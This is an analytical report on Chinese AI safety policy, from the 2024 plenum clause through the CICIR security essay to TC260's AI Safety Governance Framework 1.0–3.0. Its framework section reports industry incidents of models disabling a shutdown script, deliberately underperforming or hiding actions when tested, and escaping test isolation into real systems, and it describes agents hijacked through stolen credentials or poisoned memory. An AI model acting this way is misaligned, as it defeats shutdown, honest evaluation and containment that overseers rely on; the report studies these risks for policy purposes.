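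The emergency plan, which the Central Committee and the State Council issued three days earlier, replaced one from 2005. The legislature had already revised the underlying Emergency Response Law in June 2024, before the plenum met, so China would have had a new plan without the resolution, though perhaps not one that mentions AI. The plan lists AI safety with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies as risks that need monitoring. Officials know what to count in an outbreak of swine fever, but they have no comparably settled sign that an AI system is becoming dangerous. Concordia AI observed at the time that more detailed measures for frontier AI had not yet appeared.

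A week later, in March 2025, Premier Li Qiang's annual report to the legislature mentioned large models and robots with AI but not AI safety, which one of its drafters raised only at a press conference. The economic planning commission did refer for the first time to building safety and ethics into AI research and use. Concordia AI found the omission from Li's report unsurprising because the meeting was about macroeconomic goals. Still, the omission shows that AI safety was part of security planning but not yet one of the government's headline priorities.

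Xi went further at the Politburo's session on AI that April, calling the risks "unprecedented" and asking for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk judged this more forward-leaning than his remarks at the Politburo's previous AI session, in 2018, and much more specific than the plenum's call for a supervision system. But his wording closely resembled Item 51 of the resolution, which had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosafety. Xi repeated the formula in Shanghai in July 2026.

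Safety was the smaller part of the April session. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* stresses the session's attention to adoption and infers that China's leaders expect to compete with the United States by spreading AI through the economy and are less interested in being first to artificial general intelligence. If so, Beijing would have less reason to rush to build the most dangerous systems, but also less reason to set up a regulator for them, because most accidents with widely used AI involve ordinary products.

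The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) appeared a few weeks later. None of its chapter or section headings mentions AI. The closest is "Ensuring emerging fields are secure and reliable" (确保新兴领域安全可靠), which the Chinese table of contents lists as the last of five sections in the third chapter, where the first is on protecting the party's rule and the socialist system. "Emerging fields" was probably meant to cover AI, since the Central Committee used the same term in October 2025 for a list that includes it. An annex lists China's main national-security laws, but China had no AI law to include.

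That October text, the Central Committee's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, covers 2026 to 2030. Five-year plans follow a fixed calendar, so the resolution did not cause it to be written. Its AI passage calls for better laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines (法律法规、政策制度、应用规范、伦理准则), repeating word for word the list in the official summary of the April session. It does not repeat the resolution's call for a supervision system. A separate passage lists AI with cyberspace, data, biology and others among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national-security capacity. The recommendations treat the management of online content separately, as the 2024 resolution did, and put it under culture and socialist values.

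### Legislation

On 28 October 2025, the legislature's Standing Committee passed an amended Cybersecurity Law containing that law's first provision on AI. Article 20 commits the state to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms and to strengthen safety supervision. It is the closest the resolution's clause has come to being written into statute, and it uses the clause's central term, 安全监管, for safety supervision.

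Article 20 does not create the system, however. It stands in the law's chapter on support and promotion, names no regulator, and imposes no duties or penalties on companies. The revision also began before the plenum. The CAC first proposed it in September 2022, mainly to align the law's penalties with newer data laws, and legislators added the article on AI later.

A general AI law has made slower progress. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and two groups of scholars wrote their own drafts (Ng 2024, *AI Policy in China*). One group worked under the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other under Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. Both drafts include provisions relevant to frontier safety, special requirements for systems above a certain size, and exemptions for open-source AI. Those exemptions could matter a good deal because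 China's best-known models are open-weight.

Lawmakers were in no hurry to pass a national AI law. Ng reports that a senior official of the National People's Congress preferred to apply existing rules flexibly and run local trials rather than legislate nationally right away. In March 2025 the Congress's Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research", and Concordia AI concluded that an overarching law looked distant. A year later the economic planning commission, which is part of the executive, called for AI legislation. At that point China still had only scholars' drafts and no statute.

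The delay stems partly from how China regulates AI. Colville describes the approach as "small incisions" (小切口), in which regulators issue narrow rules and standards that they can revise quickly, rather than a single law like the European Union's AI Act. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which appeared two months after the plenum, fits this approach, and Colville treated it as the first sign of what the supervision system might contain. But TC260 tied the voluntary framework to the 2023 Initiative, not to the resolution.

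### How much the clause can bear

One view is that the resolution put frontier risk on the agenda of China's security apparatus. Sheehan provides much of the evidence for this view. Gao Wen, the scientist who lectured the Politburo at its 2018 session on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people. Without countermeasures, the paper says, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, signed joint warnings with Western colleagues in 2023 and 2024. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, weeks before the resolution came out, Yao and the head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab argued that research should urgently shift towards safety. Academics staff the government's advisory bodies and have more say in Chinese policy debates than company executives do.

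This makes it plausible that scientists' warnings reached the drafters, but nobody has shown that they did. The scientists were not united, and Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility at the same conference. Sheehan is more careful than some who cite him. On social media he called the clause the clearest indication so far that AI safety concerns had reached the top leadership, but in his longer article he wrote that the clause raised "as many questions as it answered" and that leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States.

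The opposing view is that foreigners who wanted to find a partner in Beijing read too much into a short phrase. The official study guide, which emphasizes jobs, privacy and social stability, supports this view, as do the binding rules. Ng, who thinks the clause is important, says China's AI regulations have focused on social stability and data security. Developers of public AI services must still prove that their models avoid forbidden content, and Article 20 added no comparable duty to test whether models have weapons knowledge or resist human control.

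In August 2024, Sheehan wrote that a new institution comparable to the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger signal than giving existing laboratories a role in regulation. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched six months later, with state-backed laboratories and government think tanks among its founders. The Carnegie Endowment sees the launch as part of a shift in which China has "begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks". But the association only partly meets Sheehan's description, because the institutes he had in mind exist to test frontier models, and Concordia AI could not tell what domestic mandate or testing capacity the association had.

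The sceptics are right about the rules, but they have more trouble explaining why a phrase that mattered only to foreign readers would reappear in an emergency plan for Chinese officials and in the Politburo's list of public dangers. Since the resolution, Chinese officials have regularly included AI safety in their planning for hazards. They have not settled which AI hazards to include, and catastrophic ones are at most a part. The term "security apparatus" does not describe the agencies likely to be responsible very well, since item 51 covers work that falls largely to emergency managers and product regulators, with the CAC responsible for the cyber side.

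Chinese regulators could go further without an AI law. Under the existing rules, developers submit a safety self-assessment when they register a model. Ng points out that the CAC could ask them to include in it whether the model can help develop biological weapons. Such a rule would not cover models used only internally, but it would require companies to run a test and report the result, which no step since the plenum has done for any catastrophic risk.

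## The 2024 CICIR essay on AI and national security

In December 2024, five months after the Third Plenum, an analyst close to China's security services published an essay in the journal *Contemporary China and World* that explained much more fully why AI safety matters to the state. The author heads the office of CICIR's research centre on the holistic view of national security. He or she asks the state to prevent the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields, while the plenum's clause on AI safety and the party's guide to it do not mention weapons. The essay also treats slower progress than other countries as a security risk.

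This account is based on the English summary by Concordia AI, which does not name the author and sometimes refers to "authors" in the plural. A summary like this conveys the main claims well but the emphasis less well, and it may omit arguments in the Chinese text.

### The author and the occasion

The research centre has ties to the propaganda system as well as the security services, since the party's Central Publicity Department (also called the Propaganda Department) approved its creation. Fu Xiaoqiang (2024) signed an article on the doctrine as both vice-president of CICIR and deputy secretary-general of the centre. Whoever runs the centre's office is therefore well placed to know what the party will let a security analyst publish, but not necessarily what the party intends to do.

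The essay also came out ten years after Xi's speech on the holistic view, an anniversary that Chinese journals marked with articles on the doctrine's achievements. *World Economics and Politics* invited six experts to contribute, including CICIR's president, Yang Mingjie (2024), who used AI governance as his example of what the doctrine had added to theory. In the abstract of his article, Fu credits the party with withstanding risks from politics, the economy, ideology and nature, but doesn't mention AI. Some of the year's writing on AI and national security was probably prompted as much by the anniversary as by any new concern about AI.

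### From risks to recommendations

The author begins by calling AI the newest, most dynamic and most prominent field of national security. The official list of some twenty fields contains no such ranking, and the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper has a heading on keeping political security in first place. A field can change the fastest without being the one leaders care about most. The claim is best read as a request for leaders' attention.

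The table lists the six risks in Concordia AI's summary, with a short explanation of each and a judgement on whether slower development would reduce it.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Would slower development help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Someone alters an input slightly so that a model misreads it | Yes, if operators wait before putting weak models in important systems |
| Lack of explainability | Nobody can account for a model's output | Yes, because researchers gain time |
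| Deepfakes | Forged video, images or voices deceive people | Hardly, because the tools are already widespread |
| Cyberattack | Attackers use AI as a weapon against computer systems | Partly, but defenders need capable AI too |
| Social disruption | Work and institutions change faster than people can adapt | Yes, if adoption slows as well |
| Falling behind | Other countries develop AI faster | No, it makes the problem worse |

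These risks call for different remedies. Engineers can try to repair a model that is easy to fool or impossible to explain, because those are defects. A convincing deepfake comes from a model that works well, so the remedy has to involve the people who use the model.

The author then rejects "development first, governance later" as untenable and calls for stronger early governance alongside continued technological development. The party's study guide to the plenum resolution had already criticised the same approach. The phrase also echoes "pollute first, clean up later", a familiar Chinese criticism of the country's industrial growth. However, an official who wanted to delay AI regulation could use the same comparison, since China did grow rich by polluting first.

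The author cites the plenum to support the case for oversight, and predicts five years' work on AI safety because the plenum mentioned the subject. The emergency plan and Politburo sessions of 2025 soon gave that prediction some support. But the plenum's resolution does not specify which dangers matter most. The author chose to single out CBRN misuse and to warn that scientific innovations can trigger catastrophes, and citing the plenum lends authority to those choices.

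The author makes four domestic recommendations: prevent misuse in high-risk fields such as CBRN, make AI more interpretable, take legal action against AI-driven cyberattacks, and involve several kinds of stakeholder in oversight. Abroad, the author wants cooperation in line with the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, including an AI governance institution under the United Nations.

The recommendations only loosely match the listed risks. In Concordia AI's summary, no recommendation specifically addresses deepfakes or social disruption, while CBRN misuse has a recommendation but isn't listed as a separate risk. The essay also apparently doesn't assign the work to any particular ministry. It identifies risks and gives officials a general direction, but they would still have to decide who tests a model, what counts as a failure and what happens after one.

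### Catching up and restraint

Falling behind differs from the other five risks because it depends on what other countries do. China could make its models safer every year and still be less secure, by this measure, if American models improved faster. In *A Reshaped World?*, written after the launch of ChatGPT, scholars at Huaqiao University argue that leadership in AI will shape the distribution of power among countries through its effects on standard-setting, productivity and the control of information. The fear also has historical roots. The State Council Information Office's white paper begins with the Opium War and the struggle to save the nation that followed, a period from which the party draws the lesson that backward countries get beaten.

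Most of what the CICIR author recommends would do little to slow China's AI development. A developer can train a model as fast as its chips allow and still test it for weapons knowledge before release. Prosecuting hackers does not take computing power from laboratories, and research on how models work may help engineers build better ones. In cybersecurity, technical progress can even reduce the risk. Han Honggui, a computer scientist, argued in the Central Party School's newspaper in 2025 that slow, manual defences could not keep up with AI-driven attacks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, his proposals focus more on using AI for defence than on curbing its misuse.

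But the two aims conflict in some decisions. Suppose a test shows that a new model would help a user make a pathogen, and the developer has no reliable way to remove the knowledge. Holding the model back protects the public but gives competitors time. Deciding whether to release a model's weights openly is harder still, because open releases have won Chinese companies users and influence abroad but can't be reversed. Sharing test results with a foreign government raises a similar problem, because information that would help that government guard against a hazard may also show how capable Chinese systems are.

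The author recommends pursuing development and governance together from the start. This is good advice about timing, since safeguards are usually easier to design in than to add later, but it doesn't settle which aim should give way when a safeguard reduces capability. Concordia AI doesn't report the author specifying a level of danger at which a developer would have to stop, or how far behind the United States China could tolerate being.

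Without such a rule, concern about falling behind is likely to prevail in many disputes. Officials on both sides can cite the essay, but those who want to restrict a model need evidence that it is dangerous, whereas those who want to release it can always point to a competitor.

An analyst at CICIR may not have been free to describe the conflict between development and security openly. The white paper follows Xi's formula with a section on keeping the two in "dynamic balance" (动态平衡). Writing that China must sometimes give up some progress for safety, or accept more danger to move faster, would come close to contradicting Xi. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, written for foreign readers of the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Yao (2025) likewise says that China's objective is to seize the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against unchecked development.

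Senior officials have gone a little further on competition between countries. In his January 2025 speech at Davos, Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and promised that China would not take part in "reckless" competition. Concordia AI points out that top officials rarely use the term for a specific risk and that earlier uses, in finance, coincided with government action. Ding's warning also fitted Beijing's complaints about American export controls, and he did not offer to limit any Chinese project.

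China's domestic law has so far favoured development. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* in 2025 that the country's rules help innovation by concentrating on providers of AI services and exempting research and open-source release. The group included the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, both known for open-weight models. The experts nevertheless warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. The CICIR essay, as summarised, does not discuss open release, although open release is the clearest case in which catching up can make misuse easier.

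Zhang and Li argue that regulation is itself a source of growth, and if so, the conflict would disappear. This is plausible where customers hold back because they don't trust a product. For example, a hospital may buy more diagnostic software once a regulator has checked it. But the victims of CBRN misuse would mostly be people who never bought the product, so a company may gain nothing by paying for safeguards.

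Qi Haotian (2025), a scholar at Peking University, offers a more useful approach in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"). He argues that AI relations between countries are too mixed to call either competitive or cooperative, and sorts them by how serious the risks from the technology's uses are and how easily people can identify those risks. The combinations produce four kinds of relationship, which he calls regulatory control, joint development, confrontational racing and cautious separation. Military uses, critical infrastructure and sensitive data tend to carry high risks, while commercial and social services carry lower ones. Technical faults are easier to identify than indirect effects that build up over years.

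Qi's scheme, applied to the CICIR essay, would let China compete in one use of AI and accept limits in another. But he also warns that governments judge the risk differently, so some are less willing than others to cooperate or take precautions. A country that is behind may see the same restriction as far more dangerous than the leader does. In March 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University's CISS still described how to balance innovation with preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals as a major question for policymakers and academics.

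### The missing risk

The CICIR essay does not explicitly discuss AI systems that escape human control. It repeats the party's stock phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", but given the phrase's history, this is weak evidence of concern about runaway systems.

The omission affects the remedies. Legal action against a cyberattack requires a person or organisation to accuse, and limits on CBRN misuse are aimed at users with bad intentions, so neither would do much about an AI agent that resisted correction even though everyone involved meant well. Of the domestic recommendations, interpretability is most clearly relevant to that problem, since researchers who can see how a model reaches its decisions are more likely to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goals.

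The author could have raised loss of human control without breaking any taboo. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework had done so three months earlier, and according to Concordia AI, a researcher at a government cybersecurity evaluation centre drew attention to those provisions. Two explanations for the omission seem possible, though both are guesses. The author may have thought the danger remote, as researchers at the industry ministry's think tank did a year later. Security analysts also spend their careers studying opponents, which may make them less likely to consider a machine that goes wrong by itself.

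Another CICIR analyst, Li Yan, did discuss it in a 2025 interview about US–China competition. Li, who directs the institute's research on technology and cybersecurity, named two global dangers. One was losing control of advanced AI systems that learn by themselves, a danger Li noted the UN Secretary-General had compared to pandemics. The other was that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other and enter a confrontation that nobody could contain without ways to manage a crisis.

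Li had approached the subject more abstractly the year before. *人工智能与国家安全* ("Artificial Intelligence and National Security") (Li Yan, 2024) separates understanding why AI affects national security from building the capacity to protect it. She calls the second task "securitization", by which she means designing and controlling a process that ends in practical capability. Western scholars of international relations use the word for the political act of presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. Li complained that practice had advanced but that researchers still lacked a framework to guide it. The December essay partly addresses that complaint on risks, but does less on capability.

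The warning about misjudgement points to a problem with counting a technological lag as a security risk. If Beijing and Washington each treat the other's every advance as a danger, ordinary commercial progress can look like preparation for a conflict. Li does not draw this conclusion about Chinese thinking. In Concordia AI's account, she sharply criticises the United States and describes China's course as self-reliance, openness and supervision of risks. Her appeal to a shared danger also helps the Chinese case for cooperation. The interview shows that a senior CICIR analyst could discuss loss of control in public by 2025, but it doesn't show how highly the institute ranks that risk.

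### Leadership as security in Washington

American officials also treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. In October 2024, weeks before the CICIR essay appeared, President Biden signed a national security memorandum whose title lists American leadership in AI first, followed by the use of AI for national security and then AI's safety, security and trustworthiness. Under the memorandum, the US AI Safety Institute was to test frontier models, with the developers' agreement, for dangers including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

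The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is blunter. It calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national-security imperative, and seeks fewer rules at home and stricter enforcement of chip controls abroad. But it also supports research on interpretability and control, government evaluation of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks, and better screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. Much of the domestic list in the CICIR essay also appears in the American plan, with more detail about which agencies should do the work.

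China and the United States differ mainly in their starting positions. Concordia AI concludes from the essay that some Chinese security experts want international cooperation on AI safety while still pursuing technological parity with the United States. Both countries could in principle have parity, whereas dominance by one requires the other to stay behind. But parity is probably not the limit of China's ambition. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a country that fears falling behind may still feel unsafe after catching up.

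The two countries' positions in AI also help explain their attitudes to international rules. The CICIR author supports a UN institution, whereas Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to impose central control over AI. Common limits would constrain the leading country more than the one trying to catch up, and an institution in which every state has a voice would suit a government with many friends in the Global South. The UN proposal may still be sincere, but it would be stronger evidence of concern about safety if it required China to give up something China wanted.

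Dong Ting (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua, makes a similar point about both countries in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article for *China Daily*. She writes that experts around the world recognise the dangers and call for cooperation, while states compete as hard as before. One possible reason is that countries and companies now also compete to define AI risk, each promoting the account that serves its interests. Dong prefers to see this as a necessary stage of learning under uncertainty. That reading is generous, since governments can learn a great deal about a danger without agreeing to limit it. Still, her argument is unusual because it can apply to Chinese claims as well as American ones.

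Most Chinese criticism is directed at Washington. In *大国竞争、战略稳定与治理合作* ("Great-power competition, strategic stability and cooperative governance"), Ding Di (2024), of Tongji University in Shanghai, argues that the American agenda has weakened trust between countries and held back cooperation on AI security. Ding wants China to form its own security agenda, protect its interests and guide global governance back towards mutual benefit. The criticism has some force, because chip controls make it harder for Chinese experts to argue for restraint at home. The remedy is less convincing, because a second national agenda, drawn up to protect China's own interests, could easily add to the mistrust Ding describes.

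The two governments are most alike in their suspicion of each other's chatbots. The Action Plan calls for American officials to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Li Yan says that the United States has included cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to shape what people believe, in its military planning since 2015, and that models with an ideological slant now extend its reach. *To Serve Man* (2024), a blog post introducing an article by Yang Xiaoguang and Chen Kaihua on AI risk from the perspective of national security, describes a broad consensus forming among the world's AI leaders on how to tame, exploit and control the technology. This is partly true for pathogens and cyberattacks. But while officials in Beijing and Washington may both believe that a model's political opinions can threaten national security, they will usually disagree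 about which models are a threat.

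## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The CICIR essay left open who should test an AI model and what should happen if it fails. The most detailed Chinese attempt to answer these questions is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 first published in September 2024 and has revised every September since. Over its three editions, the non-binding framework has focused increasingly on AI systems that deceive their testers or act outside their limits, while the rules that companies must obey still deal mainly with what chatbots say.

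### Drafters and force

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) during the annual cybersecurity week. Both later editions also came out under CAC guidance during cybersecurity week, but the drafting organisations have changed. The national computer emergency response centre coordinated version 2.0, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre.

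Companies also contribute to the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 list Alibaba and Huawei alongside research laboratories, universities and government-linked technical bodies. The framework therefore records what a broad group of Chinese specialists could agree on, including some at firms that would have to follow any resulting rules.

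The framework is voluntary, so its practical effect depends on how regulators use it. In a state television interview, republished as 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the framework a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. He added that companies that follow it may earn more trust from customers. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the CAC has avoided new binding rules since those on generative AI and uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. If so, the CAC can easily add a risk to the framework.

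Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, because TC260 launched 2.0 at a Chinese event a week before the UN General Assembly, and because the first edition had already led to Chinese technical standards. The framework could instead be mainly for foreign readers, since each edition has an official English version and the first two cite Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

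### The common structure

Every edition begins with principles, then classifies risks, proposes technical countermeasures and governance measures, and ends with guidance for AI developers and users. The framework pairs risks with countermeasures so that readers can find a suggested remedy for a given risk.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version, sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from defects in the technology, such as a model that invents facts or a chip with a hidden vulnerability. Application risks arise when people misuse an AI system or it goes wrong in use. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, and include AI escaping human control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and Wen both date the third class to 2025. Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to 1.0, probably because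 that edition already mentioned job losses and self-aware machines under other headings.

The guidance at the end has changed more. In 1.0, TC260 addressed developers, service providers and users separately. Since 2.0, it has arranged the advice by stage, from research through deployment and operation to everyday use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in the 2.0 guidance, including a way to restore an earlier version of a model and checks on third-party tools. The newer arrangement makes it clearer what should happen at each stage but can obscure who is responsible, especially when one company trains a model and another builds a product on it.

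### What each edition added

The first edition already covered more than ordinary product faults. Concordia AI described the edition's treatment of frontier risks as "substantial" at the time, and Geopolitechs notes that it included the extreme case of AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* lists systems that obtain resources, copy themselves and seek power among the framework's concerns. But version 1.0 was mostly a statement of aims. Wen says it concentrated on defects in the technology and problems in its use.

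In September 2025, TC260 added to the framework a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first. The revised framework calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab called the change a "major leap" in governance logic. Wang's view is informed but not independent, since his laboratory is state-backed and he was writing for the regulator's site.

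Version 2.0 also contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. A defect in a base model can spread to every product that others build from it, and criminals can retrain a model for their own purposes. The only proposed remedy was to assess such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Assessment is little use once a dangerous model is already on thousands of computers. The drafters also warned that demand for traditional labour could fall sharply, and they expanded the passages on weapons knowledge.

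By the time TC260 published version 3.0, on 14 September 2026, developers were selling agents that use tools and carry out long tasks. The preface says that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating tendency, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps build a better system, which then does the same. The preface says that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this trend go beyond human foresight and control, but it doesn't claim that anyone has lost control of it.

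They are more definite about misbehaviour in models that already exist. In the section on inherent risks, 3.0 describes models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage gives three kinds of incident:

- After a user ordered a shutdown, a model changed or disabled the shutdown script and went on working.
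- A model recognised that it was in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable result.
- To raise its test score, a model exploited weaknesses in the test environment, broke out of isolation and entered real external systems.

The drafters attribute these incidents to industry reports and name neither the models nor the companies, so the box shows that Chinese standards writers take such reports seriously but does not independently confirm them. The incidents also raise a problem for the rest of the framework. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft 3.0, describes a three-layer assessment system in which a company tests itself, a third party verifies the result and a regulator makes spot checks. All three layers depend on tests, and a model that can recognise a test might pass every one. Li's partial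 answer is to keep changing what tests contain and the situations they simulate, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework focuses on"). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre admits that routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards is still missing.

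Under application risks, Version 3.0 has separate headings for agents, robots and AI's effects on cybersecurity. It warns that novices can now order a cyberattack in plain language, that defences based on fixed rules will fail, and that uneven progress in AI will upset the balance between countries. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, stated the last concern more bluntly in September 2026. According to Outlook India, he wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

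The framework criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards, and open models because anyone can strip the safeguards out and the developer can't repair every copy. The criticism of open models is surprisingly candid, given that Chinese companies favour open release. But the framework still serves other national goals. It calls AI innovation the "first priority" and lists export controls by "individual countries" as an inherent safety risk, since they can cut off chips, software and tools. Listing them there, even though a chip embargo is not a defect in a model, repeats the CICIR essay's argument that falling behind is itself a danger.

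### Grading an agent at a power company

TC260 introduced risk grading in 2.0 and kept it in 3.0. The main criteria in 3.0 are the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of use. SESEC lists the five grades in 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning on AI risk: what are we to do?"), on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, also describes five grades in 3.0 but treats them as new.

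Suppose a power company adopts an AI agent and gradually lets it do more. The grades in the table are only plausible readings of the criteria, because TC260 expects each sector's regulators to work out the details.

| What the agent does | Setting | Intelligence | Scale | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads equipment logs and drafts maintenance reports | Essential industry, no access to controls | Summarises | One depot | Low or moderate |
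| Plans repairs and proposes which lines to switch off, for an engineer to approve | Electricity supply | Plans several steps | One city | Considerable or major |
| Switches lines by itself to balance demand | Electricity supply | Plans and acts alone | Several provinces | Extremely serious |

The same underlying model could power all three agents. Each agent's grade depends on how much freedom the company gives it to act and how much of the grid it can act on.

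Once the company has a grade, it can go through the four kinds of agent risk in 3.0. An attacker might steal the agent's credentials and give orders in its name. The agent might misunderstand its goal, for instance by postponing inspections when managers ask it to reduce costs. A weather service it consults could return false data. Someone could also plant a false record in the agent's memory, so that it keeps treating a damaged substation as sound. Elsewhere the framework adds a more unusual danger, an agent that attacks a computer system while pursuing a legitimate task. If a locked control server blocked the agent's assignment, the agent might try to break in even though no criminal had told it to.

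An appendix on managing agents recommends controls for such cases. According to OhmyNews, it advises the company to give the agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and to require a person to approve high-risk operations. When the company retires the agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure. The comparison is helpful, but an agent, unlike an employee, can be copied and can act on several substations within a second.

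The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide by the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. That is closer to what a safety engineer would want to know, but TC260's criteria are more practical. A company can say where its agent works, what it may do and how many customers depend on it, while nobody has reliable failure statistics for agents running power grids.

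TC260's approach is weak because two of its three criteria concern how people use a system. A powerful model still inside its developer's laboratory has no customers and no obvious setting, so it could receive a low grade or none. Yet the incidents in the framework's box include models that misbehaved during testing, before they were available to customers.

### From guidance to standards

The framework can become binding in stages as the authorities turn it into standards. Sheehan and Singer think the Chinese system will probably do this much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Four months after publishing 1.0, TC260 circulated a draft "AI Safety Standards System" listing the technical standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, the authorities had completed and put into effect some of these standards, which covered labelling AI-generated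 content. Ten days after 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

Much of the work since then consists of practice guides, lighter documents that TC260's secretariat issues to explain standards and advise on applying them.

| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI safety standards system, version 1.0 | Draft plan for future standards |
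| September 2025 | Responding to AI emergencies | Practice guide |
| January 2026 | Security of AI applications, general principles | Draft practice guide |
| July 2026 | Secure deployment and use of agents | Practice guide |
| September 2026 | Secure development of agents | Draft practice guide |
| From 2026 | Safety of agents | Mandatory national standard, in drafting |

The power company would use the emergency guide to classify an incident, grade it and decide how to respond. The guide carries out part of what Xi asked for at the Politburo's AI session that April, though Concordia AI points out that it does not explicitly cover frontier risks. Two large state banks helped draft the January 2026 guide on applications, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* ("AI application security guidelines: general principles"), as did data centres under the ministries or commissions for health, education and emergency management.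 Bodies like these could later adapt the general grades to hospitals, schools and banks.

TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety in 2026. A permanent group may make the work more continuous, but its importance will depend on what it finishes. Concerns can also be dropped along the way, as the passage on "long-term risks" was in 2024.

The planned standard on agents matters most because it would be mandatory. It follows a May 2026 policy from the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India reports that under this policy developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final decision. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Its effect will depend on details such as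 which tests an agent must pass and whether failing them keeps it off the market.

### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranks loss of control lower than some other official bodies do. It ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. In its report of 24 November 2025, it gave high priority to risks that are both serious and likely in current systems, and medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are common but less damaging. It placed loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence between medium and low, because it judged the potential harm very high but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology low.

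The method is reasonable for a ministry with limited staff, but it can underrate dangers that take years to prepare for. CAICT seems aware of this. Despite the low ranking, it asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, according to Concordia AI. Four months earlier, it had led the launch of a new set of voluntary company commitments that added the prevention of frontier risks, the technology site IT Home reported.

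It is unclear whether CAICT has since revised the ranking, but other parts of the state have drawn attention to loss of control. A DigiChina contributor says Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI was in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), two terms TC260 uses to classify risks. The contributor thinks this could reflect worry about flaws in models' design, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real production systems. Two weeks later TC260 included the same danger in version 3.0 of the framework.

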